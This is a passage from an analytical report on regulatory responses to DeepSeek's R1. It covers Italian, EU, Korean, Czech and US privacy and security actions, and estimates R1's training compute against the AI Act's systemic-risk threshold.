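A third regulator, the communications authority AGCOM, also claimed jurisdiction over the matter. The AGCM had to ask it for an opinion. In *Delibera 273/25/CONS* (2025), AGCOM declined to give one, saying that DeepSeek worked like a search engine and so fell under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which AGCOM enforces in Italy.

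The AGCM replied that web search was optional in the chatbot. It said that when its officials typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into Google, they got results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek answered the greeting. AGCOM, which also wanted responsibility for policing the chatbot's false answers, reserved the right to act on its own.

### Frontier AI risk in the two cases

Neither the Garante nor the AGCM considered frontier AI risk. On 28 January the Garante wrote of a "potentially high risk" to the data of millions of people in Italy, but neither its questions nor its order addressed what R1 could do.

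The AGCM dealt more directly with the model, since it obtained a promise to change how DeepSeek trains its AI. But it was concerned with wrong answers, whereas the greater danger with weapons or cyberattacks comes from correct ones. A model that invents less would be slightly more useful to everyone, including attackers.

Both regulators stayed within their remits. The Garante enforces data protection law, and could not have blocked a chatbot on the grounds that it might help someone make a pathogen. The AGCM brought its case under the law against unfair commercial practices. The Garante's speed is not a guide to how fast a regulator could judge a model's abilities, because the Garante needed only a privacy policy, a short letter from DeepSeek and a look at the website. METR's test results, by contrast, came out five weeks after the order.

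## Other European privacy regulators: inquiries, a task force and Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

Between 29 January and 14 February 2025, privacy regulators in at least ten other EU countries questioned DeepSeek, warned the public or opened investigations. There is no sign that any of them followed Italy in banning the service. The Greek regulator made one small demand, which DeepSeek met within a week. The Berlin regulator demanded much more, and when DeepSeek refused, the regulator asked Apple and Google to block the app, which they also refused to do.

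### Questions, warnings and investigations

Christakis and Raj record most of the regulators' first steps.

| Country | Date (2025) | What the regulator did | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 29 January | Questioned DeepSeek | Use of data about people in Ireland |
| Belgium | 30 January | Reportedly opened an investigation after a complaint | Several, including weak protection of children |
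| France | 30 January | Began analysing the chatbot and planned to question DeepSeek | How the system worked and its privacy risks |
| Netherlands | By 3 February | Announced an investigation and warned users | Storage of data in China |
| Croatia | By 3 February | Questioned DeepSeek | How it processed personal data |
| Luxembourg | 3 February | Warned users | No clear safeguards and no EU representative |
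| Greece | 6 February | Opened an investigation | Privacy in general, later the missing EU representative |
| Poland | 7 February | Began an analysis and warned users | Storage of data in China |
| Lithuania | 11 February | Warned users | Doubts about compliance with the GDPR |
| Germany | 14 February | Opened a joint investigation by seven state regulators | The missing EU representative |

Consumer groups in Portugal and Spain also complained to their national regulators. Christakis and Raj list both countries among those where investigations followed, but give no details of either investigation.

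Most of these inquiries have produced nothing public. In January 2026, Christakis and Raj described the European investigations as ongoing and found no follow-up to Ireland's letter. It is unclear how many were still open in late 2026, partly because a regulator can drop an inquiry it opened itself without announcing it.

Regulators can warn users immediately, without first proving a breach or getting help from the company. Poland's regulator advised "extreme caution". The chair of the Dutch regulator, Aleid Wolfsen, pointed out that users could also expose other people's data. For example, an accountant who uploads a client's tax return may be sending it to China without the client's knowledge, and could be liable.

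Luxembourg's regulator told people never to enter personal or confidential data in the online chatbot. It also advised against installing the model's files on IT systems, and was the only one of these regulators whose advice clearly covered the weights. This is odd as privacy advice, because an organisation that runs its own copy doesn't have to send anything to DeepSeek. The regulator may have been concerned about security flaws instead.

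Christakis and Raj see the warnings as a sign of weak enforcement because they left users to manage part of the risk. That seems fair, although a warning was one of the few things a regulator could do within days.

The two researchers sort the regulators' objections into five groups: unclear privacy information, data flows to China, training on personal data, children's data and the lack of an EU representative. All five concern the misuse of personal data, not what R1 could help someone do.

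### A company with no lead regulator

DeepSeek had no EU establishment, so it had no single lead regulator under the GDPR's one-stop shop. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead regulator for many American technology companies. The DPC's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, describes talks it had held in the preceding weeks, as lead regulator, with a number of global technology companies about AI agents and model training. A company with no office in Ireland would not normally be part of such talks.

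DeepSeek had no lead regulator to handle misuse of personal data across the EU, so every national authority could act against it immediately. Italy's Garante did so in two days, whereas under the one-stop shop it would normally have had to work through the lead authority in another country. But each authority's decision applied only in its own country, so Italy's ban did not protect users in France.

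German states have their own privacy regulators for private companies. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* lists the seven that announced the joint investigation: Rhineland-Palatinate, Baden-Württemberg, Thuringia, Saxony-Anhalt, Hesse, Bremen and Berlin. Six days later, the Hesse regulator published advice on AI services from outside the EU, without naming DeepSeek. It told organisations to check whether a provider had an EU representative, but left them to decide whether to use the service.

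### What the task force could do

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, discussed DeepSeek at its monthly meeting on 11 February 2025. Foo (2025) reported for Reuters that the Board widened the remit of its ChatGPT task force, set up in April 2023, to cover the enforcement of data protection law on AI in general. The Board also decided to set up a "quick response team" for urgent and sensitive matters. A spokesperson said several regulators had already started actions against DeepSeek and more might follow.

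The task force let regulators cooperate and exchange information, which was useful because many of them were asking DeepSeek similar questions. They could, for example, compare the answers DeepSeek had sent to different countries or try to agree on which articles of the GDPR it had breached. Christakis and Raj count the quick decision to widen the task force among the things European regulators did well.

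But the task force could not fine DeepSeek or order it to do anything, since those powers belong to the national regulators. The Board itself can issue binding decisions, mostly to settle disputes over a lead regulator's draft decision, but DeepSeek had no lead regulator to write one. The Board's resources are also modest. The EDPB's annual report for 2025, *Clarity in action*, gives its secretariat's size as 47 staff and its total budget for the year as about €8.8 million.

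It is hard to tell how much the task force coordinated. In May 2025, three months after the Board widened the task force's remit, the Greek and Berlin regulators were making quite different demands of DeepSeek.

### Greece asks for a representative

On 30 January, the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis asked its national regulator to investigate DeepSeek, and the regulator began investigating a week later. On 21 May it issued an interim ruling ordering DeepSeek to appoint a representative in the EU, as Article 27 of the GDPR requires of most foreign companies that serve people there. On 28 May, DeepSeek told the regulator that it had appointed Prighter, a firm in Vienna. The regulator closed that part of its investigation the next day.

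The order succeeded where broader demands had failed. Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators may get faster results by enforcing duties that a company has clearly either met or not. DeepSeek could not dispute whether it had a representative, and hiring one was presumably cheap.

Appointing Prighter gave users a small benefit, an address in Europe for requests and complaints. Luxembourg's regulator had warned that without a representative, people would find it "difficult, if not impossible" to exercise their rights. Prighter doesn't run the chatbot, however, and its appointment did not change where DeepSeek kept the data.

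### Berlin goes to the app stores

On 6 May 2025, Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, gave DeepSeek three options: withdraw its apps from the German stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending data abroad. Her office's press release, Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025), lists these options and says the GDPR applied because DeepSeek offered the app in the stores with a German description and people could use it in German. This is better evidence that DeepSeek meant to serve Germans than the Garante had for Italians, since the Garante relied mainly on a website that Italians could still open.

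DeepSeek did none of the three. Bloomberg Tax's *Apple, Google Told DeepSeek App Is Illegal in Germany* (2025) reported that DeepSeek ignored the request, while Kamp's office later described the company's response as a refusal.

The usual next step would have been a fine, the GDPR's best-known sanction. Kamp considered the breach clear, and the service was available throughout the country, but according to The Edge Singapore (2025), she decided against a fine because she would not have been able to enforce it in China.

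On 27 June Kamp's office sent notices reporting the DeepSeek app as illegal content to two companies within European regulators' reach, Apple Distribution International and Google Ireland, the subsidiaries that run the Apple and Google app stores in Europe. It coordinated with the regulators of Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen, and informed the Federal Network Agency, which enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA) in Germany. Heise's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* noted that blocking an app for a GDPR breach would have been new.

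The notices relied on Article 16 of the DSA, which requires online platforms to let anyone report illegal content. The platform must consider the report and decide what to do, but it doesn't have to agree, even when the report comes from a public authority.

A notice can still put pressure on a platform, because it can end the DSA's protection from liability for illegal content that the platform doesn't know about. It does so only if a careful company could tell from the notice, without a detailed legal examination, that the content was illegal. A company can easily tell that selling a fake handbag is illegal. But specialists disagree on whether a Chinese company's handling of chat messages breaches the GDPR's rules on data exports, so Apple and Google probably took little risk by leaving the app up.

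By August, Google had said it did not intend to remove the app, and Apple had not answered, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Both had refused by the time Kamp's office, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, wrote its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*. The office announced that it would challenge the refusals through the stores' own complaint systems, under Article 20 of the DSA. If that failed, it could take the dispute to an outside settlement body under Article 21, though such bodies cannot impose a binding solution. It is unclear what came of the planned challenge in 2026.

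Théodore Christakis, the law professor who co-wrote the survey with Raj, thinks Kamp was wrong to use an Article 16 notice. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises his argument that such a notice makes Apple and Google decide a complex privacy dispute, and that national regulators could get the same app removed from some countries' stores but not others. He would keep the GDPR as the normal route. For companies that have no EU base and won't cooperate, he would allow a formal order under Article 9 of the DSA, which a platform must obey but can challenge in court.

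His proposal would fix the main weakness of the Berlin case, because Apple and Google could not have declined an order. But Article 9 only sets out what such orders must contain. The power to issue them comes from other laws, so a privacy regulator would still have to show that one of those laws lets it give orders to an app store about another company's breach. The Berlin office describes its notices as a pragmatic way to combine the EU's digital laws, and it did at least try the easier route first.

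### Is typing a message a "transfer"?

Christakis also objects that DeepSeek may not have broken the rule that Kamp's office cited, Article 46(1) of the GDPR. The article is part of Chapter V, which covers transfers of personal data to countries outside the EU. A company may send data to such a country if the European Commission has found the country's data protection adequate, which it has not done for China, or if the company provides appropriate safeguards.

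The EDPB's guidelines set three conditions for a transfer:

- A company or other organisation that is subject to the GDPR holds or handles the data.
- It sends the data, or makes it available, to another organisation.
- The organisation that receives the data is outside the EU.

Suppose a woman in Berlin asks DeepSeek's chatbot about a rash, and her message goes directly from her phone to DeepSeek. The second condition is not met because she is a private person, not an organisation exporting data. Although the message ends up in China, this does not count as a transfer under Chapter V. The chapter also does not apply in a similar example in the guidelines.

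DeepSeek would still have to obey the rest of the GDPR, including its rules on legal basis, transparency and security. Christakis argues that a regulator should cite the rules the company has broken, as he and Raj think the Garante did with Article 32.

The Berlin regulator's annual report partly answers this by describing the breach as DeepSeek passing data on to Chinese "processors", companies that handle data on another's behalf. If DeepSeek collects the woman's message and then sends it to a separate company, all three conditions seem to hold.

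DeepSeek appears to have done this in South Korea, where the privacy regulator found that the company had sent the full text of users' messages to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a firm connected to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. That finding concerned Korean users, and DeepSeek blocked new transfers on 10 April 2025, before Kamp made her request. In its public statements, the Berlin regulator does not name the processors it had in mind.

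Christakis therefore seems right about data that DeepSeek collects and keeps itself, and Berlin has a reasonable case about data that DeepSeek passes to others. Kamp did not separate the two in her public argument. She objected both to sending data to processors and to storing it in China, where the authorities have extensive rights of access. Because there was a serious dispute about whether the main charge applied, Apple and Google could leave the matter to the courts.

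### South Korea's settlement

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) got much further with DeepSeek than any EU regulator. It wrote to the company in late January 2025, around the same time as the Garante. DeepSeek had told the Garante that the GDPR did not apply, but it admitted that it had not taken Korean law into account when it launched its service worldwide.

On 15 February, DeepSeek followed the PIPC's advice and took its app out of the Korean stores. Existing users could carry on. Over the next two months, the company:

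- appointed a local representative;
- let users keep their messages out of AI training, from 17 March;
- published a privacy policy in Korean;
- added an age check, since its terms excluded children under 14 but nothing had stopped them from signing up;
- blocked new transfers of messages to Volcano Engine.

DeepSeek also clarified one of the more alarming lines in its privacy policy, which said that it collected users' "keystroke patterns and rhythms". It told the PIPC that it had written this before deciding what data to collect and had never collected such data. It then changed the policy.

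The PIPC published its findings on 24 April, and the app returned to the stores four days later, a little over ten weeks after DeepSeek withdrew it. DeepSeek had to delete the data it had passed on and report on its compliance within 60 days. The PIPC also planned inspections at least twice a year.

Christakis and Raj attribute the difference mainly to leverage. The PIPC had a reputation for tough enforcement and, in a case involving the payment company Kakao Pay, had ordered the company to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. Korean law also held foreign companies more firmly to account through local representatives. DeepSeek may also have valued the Korean market more than any single European one.

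The content of the demands probably mattered too. According to Christakis and Raj, the PIPC's settlement required DeepSeek to have a legal basis for sending data abroad, but not to move Korean users' data out of China. DeepSeek could meet the settlement's conditions with documents, settings and a change of supplier. The same is true of the Greek order and of the warnings obtained by the AGCM, Italy's consumer authority. Kamp asked for protection equivalent to the EU's, which a company based in Hangzhou could hardly promise given the Chinese state's powers to access data.

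This doesn't explain everything. DeepSeek had already built the training opt-out for Korea and could presumably have offered it to Europeans with little extra work, but in January 2026 Christakis and Raj still found no clear equivalent in its terms for Europe. Their leverage explanation fits that omission better, because the obstacle was unlikely to be technical.

Christakis and Raj also mention a more charitable reading. DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when it released R1. It faced a single national privacy regulator in South Korea, whereas in the EU regulators from at least ten countries asked it overlapping questions, and none of them could settle the matter for the others.

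### What changed in Europe

The European section that DeepSeek added to its privacy policy in February 2025 also sets out people's rights over their data and states that the company stores the data in China. The section appeared two weeks after the Italian order and on the day the German investigation began, so European pressure in general was partly responsible for it, though no single inquiry clearly was. The appointment of an EU representative is easier to attribute, because it followed a Greek order within a week.

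These changes corrected much of the paperwork but did less to address what happened to messages after users sent them, which was the subject of most of the warnings.

### Did regulation keep Europeans away?

Christakis and Raj argue that Western restrictions at least partly worked in the West but did nothing to slow DeepSeek elsewhere. They rely mostly on estimates that Microsoft's AI Economy Institute published in January 2026. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba, 43% in Russia, 25% in Iran, 23% in Syria, 18% in Ethiopia and 17% in Zimbabwe. DeepSeek use was two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions and stayed low in North America and Europe.

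Microsoft sells AI services and backs OpenAI, so it is not a neutral source. Its president, Brad Smith, used the occasion to warn Western governments about Chinese competition in Africa. The general pattern is still plausible.

The pattern is only weak evidence that regulation kept use low in Europe, because competition explains it at least as well. DeepSeek did best where sanctions, national restrictions or cost made American chatbots hard to get. Microsoft noted that use surged where American services faced restrictions. In parts of Africa, the free chatbot also came with some Chinese phones. People in Germany or Canada had several other good chatbots with free versions, so they didn't need DeepSeek.

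Privacy regulators in North America did not block DeepSeek for the public, and the official bans that Christakis and Raj list for the United States and Canada applied to government devices and networks, but use there stayed low anyway. Most of Europe had no public block either, because regulators outside Italy mainly sent letters and published warnings. Even in Germany, which had the most determined regulator after Italy's, anyone could still install the app from Apple's or Google's store.

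The warnings may have had an effect that market shares cannot isolate. They came when public curiosity peaked, and a company's lawyers could cite them as a reason to keep DeepSeek off staff computers. DeepSeek must also have lost some Italian users when its app was removed from the Italian stores. Comparing Italy with Germany or Spain would test the ban better, as would comparing Korean figures from before and after the ten-week suspension, but Christakis and Raj do neither.

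European privacy law could also have helped DeepSeek against more careful rivals. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) covers research that links those rules to slower launches of language models. If the rules do cause delays, they would have held back companies that waited until they could comply, while DeepSeek launched first and dealt with the GDPR afterwards.

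Competition probably did more than regulation to keep DeepSeek's share low in Europe. This weakens another of Christakis and Raj's conclusions, that European regulators may have deepened Europe's dependence on American AI by holding back a Chinese company. The regulators may have deepened it a little, but Europeans already relied on American chatbots before R1 came out, and most of the regulatory actions left them free to switch to DeepSeek.

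### The downloads that no inquiry touched

Christakis and Raj cite a 960% rise in global downloads of DeepSeek's models in the nine months after R1's release as evidence that the "regulatory storm" had no visible effect on the company's worldwide growth. The figure comes from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and counts downloads of model files from Hugging Face, not use of the chatbot. A single download might serve thousands of a company's customers or never be used.

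It is also weak evidence of whether the regulators failed, because they were hardly trying to limit these downloads. The Italian order and the Berlin notices concerned the hosted service. Only Luxembourg's non-binding advice not to install the files dealt directly with the weights.

Data protection law could in principle apply to the weights because of the training data, which several regulators asked about. But Kamp's office writes elsewhere in its annual report, when discussing people's right to object to AI training, that it may be impossible to remove someone's personal data from a trained model without deleting or retraining the whole model. If the developer has published the model, the same applies to every copy. Even if a European regulator had proved that DeepSeek trained R1 unlawfully on Europeans' data, it could have ordered the company to delete its own copy but had no practical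 way to find and delete all the others.

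## Bans on government devices in Europe

On 9 July 2025, the Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from state-owned devices. The next day the country's cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, warned the operators of critical systems about them. Both measures were meant to keep official data out of China, so they exempt copies of DeepSeek's models that run locally.

### Why NÚKIB saw a threat

Privacy regulators had asked whether DeepSeek obeyed European law. NÚKIB was more worried about the Chinese laws that DeepSeek does have to obey. NÚKIB's *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) relies on five of them:

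- The National Security Law of 2015 obliges Chinese citizens and organisations to help the authorities in matters of state security.
- The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges them to support intelligence work and keep it secret.
- The Counter-Espionage Law of 2014 obliges companies to hand over information about foreign clients whom the authorities suspect of espionage.
- The Company Law of 2013 requires companies to make room for a Communist Party organisation.
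- Rules from 2021 oblige technology makers to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and forbid them to tell foreign organisations.

China's industry ministry passes the reports of software flaws it receives to the Ministry of State Security, the country's civilian intelligence service. If DeepSeek found a flaw in its app, Chinese intelligence could therefore learn of it before Czech officials who had the app on their work phones.

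Under these laws, Beijing could make DeepSeek cooperate, but they don't show that it has done so. To argue that it would, NÚKIB pointed to China's record. APT31, a hacking group linked to the Ministry of State Security, had been attacking an unclassified network of the Czech foreign ministry since 2022. NÚKIB concluded that China was "highly likely" to use DeepSeek's products for intelligence. It was not responding to a particular incident, and Masaryk University's *Warning* (2025), a notice to staff and students, calls the agency's step precautionary. Acting as a precaution seems reasonable for a security agency, since proof would probably arrive only after someone had taken documents. But NÚKIB also used classified information, so outsiders can't check its whole case.

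Some of the published evidence is weak. NÚKIB saw signs of close ties to the state in Liang Wenfeng's attendance at a symposium held by China's premier, High-Flyer's official status as a high-tech enterprise, and the companies' addresses in government-backed technology districts. Much the same would be true of many successful Chinese technology firms, though the legal argument does not depend on this evidence.

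NÚKIB found that the iPhone app sent some data unencrypted and encrypted other data with an outdated method whose keys were written into the app's code. It also found that the Android app's data could be intercepted on public Wi-Fi. Days after R1's release, security researchers had already found an unprotected DeepSeek database holding more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys.

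DeepSeek could fix flaws like these but would still be subject to Chinese law. It therefore had no obvious way to satisfy NÚKIB, whereas new settings and a better privacy policy had largely satisfied South Korea's regulator.

NÚKIB was concerned about espionage and about the personal data that helps spies choose and blackmail their targets. It mentioned censorship, including the chatbot's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square, only as context "beyond the justification for this warning". It did not consider whether DeepSeek's models could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

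### What the warning required

Under the Czech Cyber Security Act, NÚKIB issues a warning when it learns of a threat. Organisations that run computer systems covered by the law must then take the warning into account, but it is not a ban. The law covers critical infrastructure, essential services and certain "important" information systems.

NÚKIB explained these operators' duties in its guidance, *Metodický materiál k varování ze dne 10. července 2025* (2025). An operator must first add the threat from DeepSeek to its risk analysis and rate it as likely to very likely, the level NÚKIB set. It then considers the threat alongside the importance and weak points of its own systems. If the resulting risk is higher than its rules allow, it must take measures to reduce it.

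An electricity company whose engineers can reach its control network from their work phones would find it hard to justify leaving DeepSeek's app on those phones. It would also have to consider the threat when choosing suppliers and write any resulting requirements into their contracts. Under Czech law, such requirements do not count as an unlawful restriction of competition.

NÚKIB recommended ways to find and remove DeepSeek, such as searching network traffic for connections to the company's domains and uninstalling the app remotely, but left the choice of measures to the operators. The warning places no duties, even indirectly, on the public or on firms outside the Cyber Security Act. NÚKIB advised the public to think about what they typed into the chatbot, and people in senior political or public positions to avoid it.

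Charles University's *Prohibition of use of DeepSeek products* forbids staff to use the products for work on the university's devices or on private devices connected to its network. Masaryk University advised against using them even for personal purposes.

NÚKIB had dealt with similar problems before DeepSeek, issuing warnings about the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and about TikTok. In September 2025, it followed its DeepSeek warning with a more general one, *Warning* (2025), about the transfer of data to China. NÚKIB's report on the year emphasized the general warning more than the DeepSeek one, which suggests that the agency cared mainly about where data went and much less about the model's capabilities.

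### The Czech ban and its exemption

A Czech government resolution gave ministries and other central authorities 30 days to make sure that the bodies under them stopped using DeepSeek for official work, according to NÚKIB's announcement of its warning (2025). The ban applies to every state-owned device. The resolution has greater legal force than the warning, so the authorities it covers can't weigh the risk and decide to keep the app. Petr Fiala, then prime minister, announced the ban himself (Expats.cz, *Czech government bans China's DeepSeek AI, warns of security risks*, 2025).

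The ban and the warning both cover DeepSeek's app, website and programming interface. A third-party product can use the interface to send text to DeepSeek without the customer knowing. NÚKIB thought it very likely that Western companies would build DeepSeek into their products, particularly if it was cheap.

Neither measure covers DeepSeek's open models when an organisation runs them locally and they can't communicate with DeepSeek's servers. A Czech ministry may therefore run R1 on its own computers. NÚKIB wrote the exemption specifically for DeepSeek's models, so it presumably meant to include ones like R1, even though the exemption requires the model's "entire source code" to be public and DeepSeek never released R1's training data. The rules are less clear about a copy that another company, such as Microsoft, runs in its own data centre, because DeepSeek doesn't provide that service but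 the model isn't obviously "local" either.

The exemption makes sense as far as espionage is concerned, because public code can show whether a program contacts a server in China. It is harder to justify for other security problems, because nobody can read a model's parameters to find out how it will behave. DeepSeek's models were hijacked in the US government's tests, and an attacker could still do the same to a local copy that handled a ministry's email.

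### The Netherlands, Denmark, Belgium and the EU institutions

Other European countries acted before the Czech Republic. NÚKIB counted ten countries and territories that had taken measures against DeepSeek by 4 April 2025, including the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway. It attributed these measures to national security concerns and doubts about data protection, and found that restrictions on officials' devices were the most common kind.

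The Dutch government told its civil servants not to use the app, in line with its existing policy on apps from countries that run offensive cyber programmes against the Netherlands. Denmark's parliament banned the app on its own devices. Belgium was not on NÚKIB's list, but its federal government reportedly told staff in late 2025 to stop using DeepSeek for security reasons.

NÚKIB argued that such a varied group of countries must have been responding to an objective assessment of the risk. The list is weaker evidence than NÚKIB suggested, because it includes Italy and South Korea, whose best-known measures came from privacy regulators and concerned the public's data. Governments also watch one another's decisions, as NÚKIB did in citing the list, so the ten decisions were not all independent assessments.

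National governments made these decisions because the Treaty on European Union leaves national security solely to each member state. The EU could not order the Czech or Dutch government to remove an app from its officials' phones on national security grounds.

EU institutions can set rules for their own staff. In February 2023, the European Commission banned TikTok from its employees' work devices. It is unclear whether any EU institution has made a similar decision about DeepSeek.

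### What a device ban protects

A device ban closes one route by which official information could reach China. A Czech diplomat, for example, may no longer paste a confidential cable into DeepSeek on a work laptop to shorten it. The government can enforce this rule without DeepSeek's cooperation because it owns the laptop, can check what is installed on it and can discipline anyone who breaks the rule. Italy's Garante needed DeepSeek's cooperation and largely failed to get it.

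The ban is less effective once information leaves the government device. A diplomat could retype a cable into DeepSeek on a private phone, which the state's technical controls don't cover. NÚKIB recognised part of this problem when it warned that foreign intelligence services might collect sensitive information about senior people from devices outside any regulated system, but it could only offer advice on private devices.

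Everyone else in the country could still use the app. A law firm or small manufacturer not covered by the Cyber Security Act could upload its clients' contracts or its designs, and a teenager could ask the chatbot about an illness. The ban also did not affect criminals who might misuse the weights.

A ban on government devices is a narrow form of protection, but Czech institutions did have responsibility for the risk of espionage through those devices. NÚKIB had the duty to assess the risk, the government had the power to impose a ban, and the prime minister answered to parliament for the result. The ban came more than five months after R1's release, whereas the Garante acted within ten days.

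### The American order of 2026

The US government imposed a broader ban. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) signed its order on 24 July 2026 but made it public only on 19 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Several agencies and states had already banned DeepSeek from government devices. The new order required all civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they had. It also covered "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

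DHS acted under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that a federal council reviews a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defence agencies, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence services. The DeepSeek order therefore does not cover defence and intelligence agencies, and it also exempts civilian agencies' national security systems. Agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception, as TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* notes.

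The order also affects government contractors and their subcontractors, according to *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026). It doesn't stop Americans from using DeepSeek on their own computers.

| Use of DeepSeek | Czech ban on state devices | US order for civilian agencies |
|---|---|---|
| App and website | Banned | Banned |
| Third-party product that sends data to DeepSeek | Banned, through the interface | Banned |
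| Weights run locally, with no link to DeepSeek | Exempt | Apparently banned |
| Third-party product built on the weights | Exempt if it runs locally, otherwise unclear | Banned |
| Private use on a private device | Allowed | Allowed |

Most of DHS's stated reasons resemble NÚKIB's. DHS feared that officials or contractors would send sensitive data to China, where it "could produce actionable intelligence" (quoted in BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, 2026). That concern doesn't justify removing a copy of the model that sends nothing to China.

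DHS's other reason, that the models themselves might contain malware or other security flaws, could justify the broadest part of the order. But the evidence TechSpot describes is research into DeepSeek's iPhone app, which has little bearing on the weights, so this part of the order has the weakest published support. The tests in which attackers hijacked DeepSeek's agents would have provided some support. Like NÚKIB, DHS was protecting government systems, and its published reasons don't include the danger that other people might use the models to cause severe harm.

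The wider ban is also harder to enforce. An agency can monitor its network for traffic to DeepSeek's servers, as DHS told agencies to do, but a product that runs on a copy of the weights creates no such traffic. DeepSeek's licence also lets a supplier modify R1 and sell the result under another name, so the agency may have to rely on the supplier to disclose what its software is built on. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls tracking third-party versions a major challenge.

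It is unclear whether the EU or any European government has since followed the American order. To follow it, the Czech Republic would have to narrow or drop its exemption, and its ministries would then need to find out which of their suppliers' products contain a DeepSeek model.

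## The EU AI Office: whether R1 counted as a systemic-risk model

The AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises general-purpose AI models, was monitoring DeepSeek closely within nine days of R1's release, according to an internal document reported on 29 January 2025 in *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Besides data, the Office's staff were concerned about government surveillance, military applications and misuse by malicious actors. They also feared that DeepSeek would speed up the global AI race and lead competitors to compromise on safety to release models sooner.

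Misuse by malicious actors can include frontier AI risk. The privacy regulators and the Czech cybersecurity agency had left this risk out of their cases against DeepSeek. The AI Office was the obvious body to deal with it because the EU's AI Act has special rules for the most capable models. But those rules did not yet apply, and it was doubtful that R1 would fall under the strictest of them.

### Rules that had not started

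The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules for general-purpose models start in stages.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Developers' duties for new models, and the Commission's power to designate systemic-risk models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Developers' duties for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |

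The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, dated 18 July 2025, set out these dates and explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

R1 belongs in the last row. Under the guidelines, a developer puts a model on the EU market when it first uploads it to a public site from which people in the EU can download it, even if the download is free and the developer is in China. DeepSeek did that in January 2025, so it has until August 2027 to comply. The later deadline covers a model's whole "lifecycle", so it seems to apply to updated versions of R1 too.

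In January 2025, the AI Office could not order DeepSeek to do anything, though it could still have tested R1. The Commission needs legal powers to get access to a closed model, but anyone could download R1's weights. METR, which has no such powers, published its tests in March. It isn't known whether the AI Office ran its own tests. If it didn't, the reason was probably a lack of staff or of a clear duty, since nothing in the law prevented it.

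### How much computing R1 took

The AI Act sets basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for systemic-risk models. A model counts as a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic additions and multiplications that a chip performs.

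For many language models, the European Commission recommends a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token, with about two when the model processes the token and about four more when training adjusts the parameter.

The formula is for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion for each token, so 37 billion is the right number to put in. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives:

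6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

V3's training compute was a third of the threshold. Someone who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would get about 6 × 10^25 floating-point operations, six times the threshold, and wrongly conclude that V3 was a systemic-risk model.

The guidelines also allow compute to be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, Epoch AI worked backwards from the figure of about 3 × 10^24 and found that DeepSeek's chips would have had to run at around 23% of their top speed. This is plausible, since Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35% for this kind of training in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. To cross the threshold in the 2.788 million chip hours DeepSeek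 reported, the chips would have had to run at about two-thirds of their top speed, well above that range.

Both estimates depend on DeepSeek's own published figures, but DeepSeek would have had to understate its training compute roughly threefold to hide a model that exceeded the threshold.

R1's extra training added very little computation. DeepSeek reported that it took 147,000 chip hours. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* gives the number of chips as 512, so the training lasted about 12 days. Epoch AI puts the chips' top speed at 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second and assumes that reinforcement learning, the method behind most of R1's extra training, runs at 5 to 20% of that speed. On those assumptions, the extra training took between 2.6 × 10^22 and 1.0 × 10^23 operations.

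| Training | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training run | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Extra training for R1 | 0.03 to 0.10 × 10^24 | 0.3 to 1% |
| Total | About 3.4 × 10^24 | About 34% |

V3's own finishing stages would add a little more, since they took about 4% of its chip hours.

A stricter count also wouldn't have changed the result much. DeepSeek left its earlier research out of V3's published cost, but under the guidelines a developer doesn't have to count experiments that helped only because its staff learned from them.

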